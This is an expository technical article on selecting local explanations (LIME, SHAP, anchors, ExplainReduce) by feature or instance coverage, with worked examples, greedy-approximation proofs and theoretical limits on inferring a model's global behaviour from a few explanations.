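# Can a handful of local explanations support global understanding of a neural model? Evidence and limits for feature-coverage selection

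## Local explanations and the step to beliefs about the whole model

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave its output on one input. Modern classifiers, especially neural networks, use so many numerical parameters that nobody can find the reason for an output by reading them. For text, a common form of local explanation assigns a number, called an attribution weight, to each word that mattered. The weight's sign shows the direction in which the word pushed the prediction, and its size shows how far.

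Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, trained a neural network to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. It labelled this one positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." In the explanation, "sucks" had a weight of −0.23, but this was outweighed by a baseline and the positive weights of "funny" and "moment", which added up to 1.04. The total was about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means certainly positive.

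*ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) points out that readers of explanations usually care less about a single input, such as one film review, than about broader questions, such as whether the model relies on accidental patterns in its data. A global belief is a claim about how a model behaves across inputs, for instance that it ignores words like "the" and "of". Since nobody can read an explanation for every input, some methods pick a handful. The original one, submodular pick, looks for a few explanations that together show the features with the most importance across a dataset. The hope is that a person who reads those few will form accurate beliefs about the whole model.

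### How LIME arrives at the weights

The weights in the film review come from LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced together with submodular pick. LIME needs no access to the inside of a model because it only submits inputs and records outputs. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) sets out the standard version for text, which works as follows on a ten-word review.

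To make an altered copy of the review, LIME draws a random number *s* between 1 and 10, picks that many of the review's distinct words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. It makes 5,000 copies by default, runs the classifier on each, and records the predicted probability of "positive".

Copies close to the original count for more in what follows. The importance of a copy depends only on the share of words it has lost:

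$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-s/d})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of distinct words in the review, and ν is the bandwidth, which defaults to 0.25. For the ten-word review, a copy missing one word has an importance of 0.98, a copy missing five has 0.50, and a copy missing nine has 0.02.

The last step is a linear fit. LIME describes each copy by a row of ones and zeros, *z*, for the words that are present and absent, and looks for the weights *w* that make

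$$\sum_i \pi_i \,(f_i - w \cdot z_i)^2$$

as small as possible, where *f* is the classifier's output on the copy. At most *K* words may have a weight other than zero. Ribeiro and colleagues first choose the *K* words with the lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then set the weights of the survivors by least squares. The cap is there for the reader, who could make nothing of several hundred weights. Hase and Bansal set it at five.

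A LIME weight is therefore roughly how much a word's presence raises the predicted probability across the damaged copies of a single text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to that text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) reports that LIME remains popular despite documented instability from one run to the next.

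*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the main alternative to LIME, which is based on a rule from cooperative game theory. In principle, SHAP adds an input's features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature a weight equal to its average effect on the expected prediction. The weights add up exactly to the difference between the prediction for this input and the model's average prediction, which LIME's weights need not do.

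### Why people want global beliefs, and read so little

Deploying a model means trusting it on all its future inputs. The usual evidence for that trust is accuracy on held-out data, which is misleading when the held-out data share the quirks of the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a non-neural classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on held-out posts. But when they explained one of its predictions, the explanation put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Such a word is called a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in real use.

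Fairness is another reason to inspect a model. Developers can measure some kinds of discrimination directly, but only for the attributes they thought to list. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) argues that any such list is probably incomplete, so someone still has to examine what the model does. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that the kind of explanation should depend on its purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs the reason for one decision, whereas an auditor searching for bias needs to know which patterns hold in general.

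For text models, people's patience usually limits the number of explanations more than computing time does. LIME could explain a prediction of a thousand-tree random forest in under three seconds on a 2016 laptop. Ribeiro and colleagues represent patience by a budget *B*, the number of explanations someone is willing to look at, and set it to six in one of their experiments. Zhou and colleagues call the manual inspection of thirty explanations "quite cumbersome", and thirty is 1.4% of the 2,210 sentences in their test set. Memory is also a limit. Hase and Bansal showed students sixteen explained examples, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned when they needed to use it.

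So the reader has to extrapolate, and nothing in LIME justifies doing so. Ribeiro and colleagues write that local fidelity, meaning agreement with the model near one input, does not imply global fidelity. A feature that matters across the dataset may be irrelevant near a given input, and vice versa. This limit follows from the fitting procedure. Every copy behind the −0.23 for "sucks" is a fragment of the same ten-word review, so the fit contains no information about "sucks" in a review of a vampire film. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore explained several representative predictions and let the reader put together the overall picture.

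How quickly people do this is easy to underrate. In one positive review that Zhou and colleagues discuss, SHAP gave "memorable" a weight of 0.48 and "for" a weight of −0.02. It is tempting to conclude that the model rewards strongly positive words and ignores function words. Yet nobody would infer from one correct prediction that a classifier is accurate on positive reviews, because a coin would have got that one right half the time. For accuracy there are standard tables computed over a whole test set. Zhou and colleagues knew of no equivalent for beliefs about behaviour. (Marco Tulio Ribeiro, the first author of the LIME paper, is one of the three.)

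### Three links that can fail

A person who forms a belief about a whole model from local explanations relies on the explanations themselves, on how they were selected, and on their own inference from them. Any one of these can fail even when the other two are sound.

An explanation fails when its weights misdescribe the model even for the input it explains. In an example from Hase and Bansal, a network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME named five words, all with weights smaller than 0.04 in size, against a baseline of 0.91. Replacing three of those words turned the prediction negative, and Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME had missed what the prediction depended on. One could object that LIME only deletes words, while one of the replacements was "devoid", which the original review did not contain. On that reading, the weights were right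 about deletion, and a reader who relied on them went wrong by applying them to substitution. It can therefore be hard to tell whether the explanation is wrong or the reader has applied it too broadly.

A selection of explanations can leave out important behavior even if every weight is right. Suppose none of the ten chosen reviews contains a negation. The reader then has ten correct explanations but can't learn from them how the network handles "not", or even that this information is missing.

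People use their own common sense to extend an explanation to new cases, but *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) warns that the model may generalise differently. Someone who sees a large weight on "memorable" will expect one on "charming", because the two words seem alike to a person. Better explanations do not automatically fix this problem. Zhou and colleagues observe that the most correct explanation would be a complete trace of the model's computation, which would also be among the hardest to understand.

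Many experiments test the links together by giving people explanations and checking whether they do better at some task. Zhou and colleagues note that such studies have mostly reported negative results, and that the design makes it hard to tell why.

### Four measures of understanding

People's sense that they understand a model is a poor guide to whether they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tend to make people feel they understand more, but have mixed effects on how well they understand when tested. In Hase and Bansal's text experiment, rating an explanation one point higher on a seven-point scale was associated with anything from a 2.9-point fall to a 5.2-point rise in the accuracy of people's predictions. The studies relevant to global understanding therefore test people on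 tasks, four of which recur.

One is to predict the model's output on new inputs. A model's simulatability is how well a person can do this for inputs they have not seen explained. (Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), uses the word more strictly, for a model whose every calculation a person could step through in reasonable time.) Hase and Bansal had people study sixteen examples without explanations and predict the network's output on new ones, then study the same sixteen with explanations and predict again, so that any gain was attributable to the explanations. The network was right on 81% of test reviews, so a participant who read the reviews well would have matched it about four times in five while knowing nothing about it. Hase and Bansal prevented this by showing equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions.

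Researchers still use this measure for language models, sometimes with a second language model in place of a person. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how each of three smaller models would answer a question about a passage, given an explanation of that model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Naming the most important word changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, while naming the most important sentence added 9.9 to 16.9 points. The models' own step-by-step reasoning added the most, 18 to 24 points, but much of that gain remained when the reasoning came from a model other than the one being predicted. An explanation can therefore improve predictions by clarifying the passage, without improving understanding of the model.

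A more modest task is to state correctly what a feature does. Rong and colleagues describe studies that ask people which features a model uses, or whether raising a given feature would raise the prediction. For text, a researcher can compare a belief such as "the model ignores function words" with the weights of all the function words in a test set. This comparison treats the weights as correct, so it tests the selection of explanations and the inference drawn from them, but not the explanations themselves.

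People can also choose the better of two models using explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues showed participants explanations from the newsgroup classifier beside those from a better version, which was trained after much of the misleading vocabulary had been removed but had lower held-out accuracy. They asked participants which model would do better in the real world.

The remaining task is to find a planted fault. The same team trained a classifier on twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then asked graduate students how they thought it told the animals apart. Because the team had planted the fault, they knew the correct answer.

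These measures can disagree because they require different amounts of knowledge. A person needs to notice only one suspicious feature to reject the worse of two models or to spot the snow. Predicting an output requires a sense of how all the features combine, including those that push the output in opposite directions. Someone who noticed a single striking word could therefore pass the easier tests and still predict outputs little better than chance.

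*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar split within one experiment. Participants guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence. With a simple linear classifier, people who had seen its word weights during training guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% for people who had not, which is no real difference. Yet their edits to fresh reviews, made without the weights in view, cut the classifier's confidence by 8.9 points on average, against 5.9 for the other group. With BERT, a neural language model, local explanations from LIME and from a gradient-based method gave no advantage in editing. Global word weights did help, and these came from a linear model trained to imitate BERT.

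## How selection by feature coverage works

To avoid repetition, submodular pick scores a set of explanations as a whole and gives no credit for repeated features. If a reader can look at only six explanations and picks the inputs at random, the same few words will probably appear several times, because the words that matter in one review often matter in the next.

### From weights to a coverage score

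The algorithm starts by explaining every input in a dataset. It stores the results in an explanation matrix, *W*, with one row per input and one column per feature. For text, the features are words, and the entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of word *j*'s weight in the explanation of text *i*. Most entries are zero, either because the text lacks the word or because LIME, which limits the number of words in each explanation, left it out.

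Filling the matrix is the slow part. At three seconds per explanation, the 2,210 test sentences that Zhou and colleagues used would take nearly two hours. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain each prediction of an image network, and at that rate 2,210 inputs would take about fifteen days.

Each feature then gets an importance, which is the square root of its column's sum:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

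A word can have high importance because it has large weights in a few texts or small weights in many. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted features that explain many inputs to rank above features that explain few. They proposed this formula only for text.

The coverage of a chosen set *V* is the total importance of the features that appear in it:

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0]\; I_j$$

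The bracketed term equals 1 if word *j* has a nonzero weight in at least one chosen explanation, and 0 otherwise. The size of a weight therefore affects a word's importance but not whether the reader counts as having seen the word, for which even a weight of 0.01 is enough.

The method therefore depends heavily on LIME's cap on the number of features in each explanation. If the inputs are rows of a spreadsheet with the same twelve columns, and each explanation gives a weight to all twelve, then any single explanation covers every column. Good and bad sets of explanations therefore get the same score.

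Submodular pick searches greedily for the set of at most *B* explanations with the highest coverage. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the explanation that raises coverage the most, until it has *B* explanations.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has five short reviews, R1 to R5. For simplicity, the weights in each review add up to the network's score, and a score above zero means "positive".

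| | great | boring | not | plot | refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | +0.5 | | | +0.2 | |
| R2 | +0.4 | | −0.3 | | |
| R3 | | −0.6 | | −0.2 | |
| R4 | | −0.5 | +0.3 | | |
| R5 | | | | | −0.49 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Importance | 0.949 | 1.049 | 0.775 | 0.632 | 0.700 |

The five importances add up to 4.105, the most that any set can cover. *W* holds absolute values, so "not" counts as a single feature with a sum of 0.6, even though it lowers the score in R2 and raises it in R4.

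With a budget of two, the algorithm first picks R4, because its features "boring" and "not" together add 1.823 to the coverage. R2 would add 1.723, R3 1.681, R1 1.581 and R5 0.700.

Once R4 is selected, R2's gain falls to 0.949 because R4 already covers "not", and R3's falls to 0.632 because R4 already covers "boring". R1 shares no word with R4 and keeps its full gain of 1.581, so it moves from fourth place to first. Together, R4 and R1 cover 3.405 of 4.105, or 83%. R2 and R3 would have covered the same four words, so the algorithm happens to find one of two equally good pairs.

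With a budget of three, R2 and R3 have nothing left to add. R5 brings 0.700 for "refund", and coverage reaches 100%.

### Why greedy choice comes close to the best

Checking every possible set is impractical for a real dataset. There are about 160 quadrillion ways to choose six explanations from 2,210, whereas greedy choice makes about 13,000 comparisons. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Greedy choice may not find the set with the best coverage, but it falls short by only a limited amount.

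The limit comes from diminishing returns. An explanation's gain is the total importance of its words that the reader has not yet seen. Adding explanations to the chosen set never increases the number of unseen words, so the gain never rises. R2's gain was 1.723 at the start, 0.949 after R4, and zero after R1. Mathematicians call a score with this property submodular, which gives the algorithm its name.

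The proof compares greedy selection with the best set of *B* explanations, *V\**. The gap is the difference between *V\**'s coverage and the coverage greedy selection has reached so far.

Imagine adding all *B* members of *V\** to the explanations already chosen. Coverage would rise to at least *c(V\*)*, because an extra explanation never lowers it, so together the *B* additions would close the whole gap. By diminishing returns, each of them would gain at least as much if it were added by itself, right now. Their *B* separate gains therefore sum to at least the gap, and the largest is at least 1/*B* of it. Greedy choice takes the largest gain on offer, so every step removes at least 1/*B* of whatever gap remains. After *B* steps,

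$$c(V^*) - c(V_B) \;\le\; \left(1-\tfrac{1}{B}\right)^B c(V^*) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{e}\, c(V^*)$$

and greedy choice has reached at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the best possible coverage. For small budgets the middle term gives a slightly better figure: 75% when *B* is 2 and 67% when it is 6. The same argument works for any score that never falls as the set grows and that has diminishing returns, and *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization* sets it out in that general form.

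Greedy selection sometimes misses the best set. Suppose the algorithm can pick two of three reviews, and every weight is 0.5. The first review shows "great" and "plot", the second "boring" and "not", and the third "great" and "boring". Since "great" and "boring" each occur twice, they have the highest importance, and the algorithm picks the third review first. Either remaining review adds only one new word, so the selected pair covers 79% of the total importance. The first two reviews together would have covered all of it.

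The guarantee is also easy to misread, because the 63% is a share of what the best set of *B* explanations could cover, not of the total importance of all features. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with a budget of six, each explanation had at most six words, so participants saw no more than 36 different words. If a network's behaviour depends on thousands of words, even the best six explanations may cover a small part of the total importance, and greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve only about 63% of that coverage.

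### What the importance formula favours

Taking the square root of each column sum, or dividing the sum by the number of inputs, does not change the order of the features. Many interpretability tools rank features by the average size of their weights over all inputs, a practice that Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, describe as makeshift. Submodular pick therefore prioritizes the same features that a bar chart of those averages would put at the top. The chosen explanations also show the setting in which each feature acted.

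The root can change which explanation the algorithm picks when it adds importances together. Suppose one explanation shows a single word with a column sum of 9, while another shows three words with sums of 2 each. Without the root, the first explanation scores higher, 9 to 6. With it, the second does, 4.24 to 3. The root reduces the advantage of very common words and so favours explanations that show several moderately important ones.

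Counting each word as either covered or not pushes the selection further in the same direction. "Boring" is the most important word in the worked example, yet it contributes nothing to any choice after R4, because a word counts only the first time it is covered, however often it occurs. Later picks therefore go to uncovered words, which are increasingly rare; "refund" is a mild example. A reader with a large budget ends up inspecting explanations chosen for words that mattered in only one or two texts.

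The formula also rests on assumptions that *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) makes explicit. One is that weights from different inputs are comparable. But a weight's size depends partly on how many words share the explanation and on how high the prediction was, so 0.3 in one review may mean more than 0.3 in another. Another assumption is that more frequent words have more influence. But words such as "the" and "is" appear everywhere, and many tiny weights can add up to a large sum.

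To test the formula, van der Linden and colleagues ranked words by global importance, deleted them from each test document in that order, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They did this for one network that classified the sentiment of single sentences and another that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. With the square-root formula, the first deletions had no more effect than deleting words at random, and the whole ranking did only slightly better than chance.

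Two replacements did much better. The first divides a word's summed weights by the number of explanations that contain it. The second keeps the square root but reduces it for words whose importance is spread evenly over several predicted classes.

In *NormLime*, Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019) instead try to make weights comparable across explanations. They multiply each weight by its share of the total weight in its explanation, then average over the explanations that use the feature. In their survey, people preferred the resulting pictures to those from three other methods, though this does not show that the pictures were more accurate.

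Applied to the five reviews, the formulas give quite different values:

| | Square root of sum | Average per appearance | Average, scaled by share of explanation | Square root, scaled by class consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 1.049 | 0.550 | 0.381 | 1.049 |
| great | 0.949 | 0.450 | 0.293 | 0.949 |
| not | 0.775 | 0.300 | 0.121 | 0 |
| refund | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.700 |
| plot | 0.632 | 0.200 | 0.054 | 0 |

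With the plain average, greedy selection still picks R4, R1 and R5 in that order. With the formula from *NormLime*, "refund" becomes the most important word because it is the only word in its explanation. R5 is then picked second, and a reader with a budget of two never sees "great". The class-consistency formula gives "not" an importance of zero because its weight is divided equally between a positive and a negative review. That makes sense for punctuation but seems a mistake for a negation, which is supposed to work in both directions.

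The square-root formula's poor performance probably matters less for submodular pick than for a bar chart. A useless common word stays at the top of a bar chart, but in submodular pick it loses its influence as soon as one chosen explanation contains it. It still distorts the early choices and inflates the coverage figure, so a set could reach 83% partly by covering words like "the", "and" and "is".

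### Choosing explanations by the inputs they fit

Submodular pick selects explanations by which features they show the reader, while another approach selects them by how many inputs they account for. Attribution weights are hard to use in the second approach because they don't indicate where they stop applying.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the weights with rules. An anchor is an if-then rule that almost fixes the model's prediction whenever its conditions hold. For example, a network rated "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor was the presence of both "not" and "bad". Formally, a rule *A* that holds for an input *x* is an anchor if

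$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(z) = f(x)]\big] \ge 0.95$$

Here *f* is the model, and *z* is an altered copy of *x* that still satisfies the rule. For the rule to pass, at least 95% of such copies must get the same prediction as *x*. For text, the copies keep the words in the rule and replace others with similar words of the same part of speech. The algorithm can't check every copy, so it samples them until it is confident that the rule passes.

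The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten most precise candidates at each stage and returns the most widely applicable rule that is precise enough. Some predictions have no short anchor. One prediction about a man's income lay so close to the model's decision boundary that its anchor had nine conditions, and a rule that specific is of little use for any other input.

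To describe the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues choose a set of anchors that together apply to as many validation inputs as possible. The objective is instance coverage, the share of inputs to which at least one chosen explanation applies. Instance coverage also has diminishing returns, because an anchor adds nothing for inputs that earlier anchors already cover, so the greedy algorithm and its guarantee still apply. Two anchors with opposite predictions could apply to the same input, but Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because selecting for coverage favours anchors that overlap little.

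A reader can quickly tell whether an anchor applies to a new sentence, which is an advantage over a list of weights. For text, however, the 95% precision is measured on rewritten versions of one sentence. Treating a different review as covered by the anchor "not, bad" assumes that the rule will work as well there. This assumption is safer for tables, because the altered copies used to measure precision are made from rows of the validation data.

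ExplainReduce takes a different route to the same end. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, treat each local explanation as a small model in its own right, one that can make predictions for inputs other than its own. They run every local model on every input and record how far each prediction is from the real model's. An input counts as covered if at least one chosen local model comes within a tolerance ε:

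$$C(S) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\big\{\, j : \min_{i \in S} \ell\big(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\big) \le \varepsilon \,\big\}\Big|$$

Here *S* is the chosen set, $g_i$ is a local model, and ℓ measures the error.

Maximising this share is one of three objectives that Seppäläinen and colleagues define. The second is to minimise the average error, using the best chosen model for each input and ignoring the tolerance. These two objectives can favour different models, even when only one model is to be chosen. With a tolerance of 0.1, a local model with errors of 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.9 on four inputs covers three of them and has an average error of 0.285. A local model with an error of 0.15 on all four inputs covers none but has a lower average error. The third objective is a weighted mixture of the share covered and the reduction in average error, with equal weights by default.

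Greedy selection has the 63% guarantee for all three, but for average error it applies to the improvement over a starting point, not to the error itself. In tests, the greedy sets came close to the optimum, and about five local models often matched the full collection.

The "min" in the formula means that an input counts as covered if at least one chosen model predicts it well. Finding out which one requires the real model's output. For new inputs, Seppäläinen and colleagues find the most similar training input and use the local model assigned to it. A person with five explanations and a new case has to make that match without help, which is difficult.

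### One word for several quantities

"Coverage" means different things in papers that use almost the same algorithm. In submodular pick, it is a sum of feature importances. *L2GTX* (2026) keeps this meaning for time-series data, with clusters of similar events in place of words. *Anchors* uses the word in three ways: how widely a single rule applies, the share of inputs that a set of rules applies to, and, in its user study, the share of inputs that participants felt confident enough to predict.

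Other work defines coverage by similarity between inputs. *GnnXemplar* (2025) explains neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. It chooses example nodes, and a node's coverage depends on how many other nodes have it among their nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. Seppäläinen and colleagues compare their method with one that counts the inputs within a fixed distance of a chosen explanation. Neither measure accounts for whether the reader has seen a particular feature.

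*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) again measures coverage by counting inputs. It reports that ten or fewer explanations, out of thousands, together apply to every image in a group on which a model behaves the same way. Those explanations may still leave out important features, whereas submodular pick selects explanations for the important features they cover.

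Suppose three anchors hold in the five-review example: "great" means positive, "boring" means negative, and "refund" means negative. Together they apply to all five reviews, so instance coverage is 100%. But the reader never sees "not" or "plot", and feature coverage is 66%.

By contrast, submodular pick's choice of R4, R1 and R5 has 100% feature coverage, but the three explanations do not predict every review accurately when used as local models, as in ExplainReduce. R3's score is −0.8, and the closest prediction is −0.5, from R4's explanation, which has a weight for "boring" but none for "plot". The error of 0.3 exceeds the tolerance of 0.15, so R3 is not covered.

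R2, with a score of 0.1, is covered only by accident. The explanations that share a word with it, R1's and R4's, predict 0.5 and 0.3, which are both outside the tolerance. R5's explanation has only one weight, for "refund". R2 does not contain that word, so R5's explanation predicts 0 for it, which is within the tolerance.

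## What theory says about inferring the whole from a few

Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible feature coverage, but this does not make a reader's conclusions from the chosen explanations more likely to be true. In the five-review example, R1 and R4 together cover 3.405 of the total importance, and so do R2 and R3. Submodular pick maximises only this coverage, so the two pairs tie. All four explanations are correct, yet the pairs lead to opposite conclusions. A reader of R1 and R4 sees "plot" with a weight of +0.2 and "not" with +0.3, and will suppose that both words raise the score. A reader of R2 and R3 sees −0.2 and −0.3, and will suppose that both lower it.

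A larger budget can still leave the reader with a wrong belief about "not". With R4, R1 and R5, coverage reaches 100%, but "not" and "plot" have each appeared only once, with a positive weight. R2 would correct the belief about "not", but it no longer adds any coverage.

### What feature coverage leaves out

The explanation matrix holds absolute values, so the sign is lost. Size and frequency affect a word's importance, but the reader never sees the column sums. Across R4, R1 and R5, "boring" and "refund" each appear once, so the reader can't tell that "boring" mattered in twice as many reviews as "refund".

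The score adds up single words and does not depend on which words appear beside them, so it leaves out interactions, meaning effects that depend on two or more features together. In the example, "not" lowers the score beside "great" and raises it beside "boring", as a negation should. An accurate belief has to be about the pair of words, since no belief about "not" alone comes close.

Part of this is easy to fix by giving each word two columns, one for its positive weights and one for its negative weights. The 63% guarantee still holds. Greedy selection then picks R4 followed by R2, so a reader who sees only two reviews sees "not" with both a positive and a negative weight. But R5 comes third, and "plot" does not appear until the fourth pick. Covering every word with every sign it takes requires all five reviews. A small set of reviews cannot cover interactions the same way, because a vocabulary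 of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs.

### How much a run of agreeing cases rules out

Suppose that someone gives up on coverage and tests the belief that "not" lowers the score by drawing *n* random reviews that contain the word. All of them agree with the belief. If exceptions make up a share *p* of such reviews, the chance of meeting none is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the reader can rule out only the values of *p* for which that chance is below 5%. Exceptions may therefore still be as common as

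$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If ten out of ten randomly chosen reviews agree, the 95% upper confidence bound on the exception rate is 26%. With thirty out of thirty, the number Zhou and colleagues found cumbersome to inspect, the bound is 9.5%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 reviews without an exception.

These figures also assume the favourable case, in which every review drawn contains "not". If only one review in ten does, ten random reviews will include about one, and a single agreeing case is consistent with an exception rate of up to 95%. The figures hold only if the reader chose the belief before seeing the cases, since almost any ten cases fit some pattern. A reader who wants 95% confidence in twenty beliefs at once, with ten agreeing cases for each, can rule out only exception rates above 45%.

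Even these bounds do not apply to coverage-based selection. They assume that a random draw hits an exception with probability *p*, but greedy selection is not random. It picks R4 ahead of R2 because "boring" is more important than "great", so the sign of "not" that the reader sees depends on a comparison unrelated to "not".

The result can be far from typical. For example, "not" might lower the score in 990 reviews and raise it in ten that also share an important word the others lack. Greedy selection may well start with one of the ten. The other 990 reviews then get no credit for containing "not", so selection is less likely to include another example of the word.

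It would be sensible to use the chosen explanations to form beliefs and a fresh random sample to test them. Beliefs about weights can be tested even more simply. Submodular pick has to explain every input before it can choose any, so a computer could count how often the weight of "not", for example, is negative. Any errors in the weights would still affect that count.

### How many inputs it takes to check an explanation

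In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how an outsider could detect such errors. They imagine a company that uses a model to screen job applications and has reason to make its explanations look fair. An auditor receives a random sample of applicants, with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each, but cannot submit applicants of their own.

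An explanation here consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that should agree with the model inside it. Anchors fit this description directly. LIME and gradient-based methods fit it more loosely, as linear classifiers that approximate the model in some small neighbourhood. SHAP does not fit, because its weights do not correspond to any clear region.

The auditor wants to know what share of the explanations are bad, meaning that the simple classifier disagrees with the model on more than a fraction γ of the region. Judging an explanation requires other inputs from the same region, so the size of the regions matters most. The locality, λ, is the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time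 whenever the number of sampled inputs satisfies

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, and ε is the larger of two tolerances: $\varepsilon_1$, the slack on the threshold γ, and $\varepsilon_2$, the slack on the estimated share. In the other direction, an auditor who uses half of the sample to test the explanations of the other half will succeed with about

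$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

inputs, apart from constants and logarithms. For small tolerances, both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ, so an auditor needs about ten times as much data when the regions are a tenth of the size.

In high dimensions, the region a local explanation covers can contain very little of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider data on three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions, where the model gives one label to the inner and outer spheres and the opposite label to the middle one. Suppose a point on the outer sphere is explained by a linear classifier that applies within a ball. Either the classifier disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of that region, or the region contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. This limit is one in 19,683 inputs with ten features and about one in 1.2 billion with twenty. In the twenty-feature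 case, an auditor would have to sample at least about 1.2 billion inputs before expecting one to land in the region.

The same numbers limit instance coverage. If each of ten explanations applies to one input in 19,683, together they apply to at most one in about 2,000, regardless of how they were selected.

The lower bound holds for almost any continuous data distribution, but it is a worst case over models and explanations. It also assumes tolerances below 1/48, a threshold γ below 1/3 and a locality smaller than $\varepsilon_2^2$. The spheres are a deliberately difficult example. More importantly, a developer who runs submodular pick on their own model can, unlike the auditor, make as many inputs inside a region as they like. For text, though, those inputs are again only fragments of one review.

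### Different models with the same weights

Even a correctly computed weight may not mean what readers take it to mean. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the weight it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a path from a reference input.

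A model with one feature is enough to see the problem. Completeness then leaves no choice about the weight:

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Changing the model only away from *x* can give its average, and therefore the weight, any value. So two models that are identical near *x* can have different weights, and a model that rises at *x* can have the same weight as one that falls there. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features.

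Now suppose that a person uses the weights to decide which of two behaviours a model has near *x*, for instance whether raising a feature raises the output. Call the share of correct answers in the worst case "specificity" for models with the first behaviour and "sensitivity" for models with the second. Whatever rule the person uses,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and a coin toss already achieves equality.

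The theorem has two main assumptions. Some of the data that SHAP averages over must lie outside the neighbourhood of *x*, which is almost always true. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near *x* with two linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a standard component, meet this condition because they can reproduce any piecewise-linear function.

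The theorem does not cover everything in the earlier examples. It requires features with more than a few possible values, so it does not directly apply to words that are either present or absent. It also does not apply to LIME, because LIME's weights are not complete.

The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the weights are reliable for models that training produces in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and explained 20 test inputs per network. They used the weights to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance almost everywhere. LIME and plain gradients did much better than chance on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method was clearly better than chance on the three image datasets.

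Their alternative is to change the feature many times and look at the output. For a sufficiently smooth model, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether it is sensitive to a group of ten features near one input, detecting over 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms. Four LIME explanations at the default setting use the same number of evaluations.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that SHAP weights can be misleading even when they are computed for every input in the data. In the paper's example, the data lie on a ring and the model clearly depends on both features, yet the first feature has a SHAP weight of exactly zero at every point of the ring. This happens because SHAP combines the first feature of one input with the second feature of another. Many of these combinations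 lie off the ring, where no data occur, and the model's outputs there can cancel out the feature's effect.

Submodular pick represents such a feature as a column of zeros, so its importance is zero and a set of explanations can reach 100% coverage without it. This would be true even if the budget were large enough to include the whole dataset.

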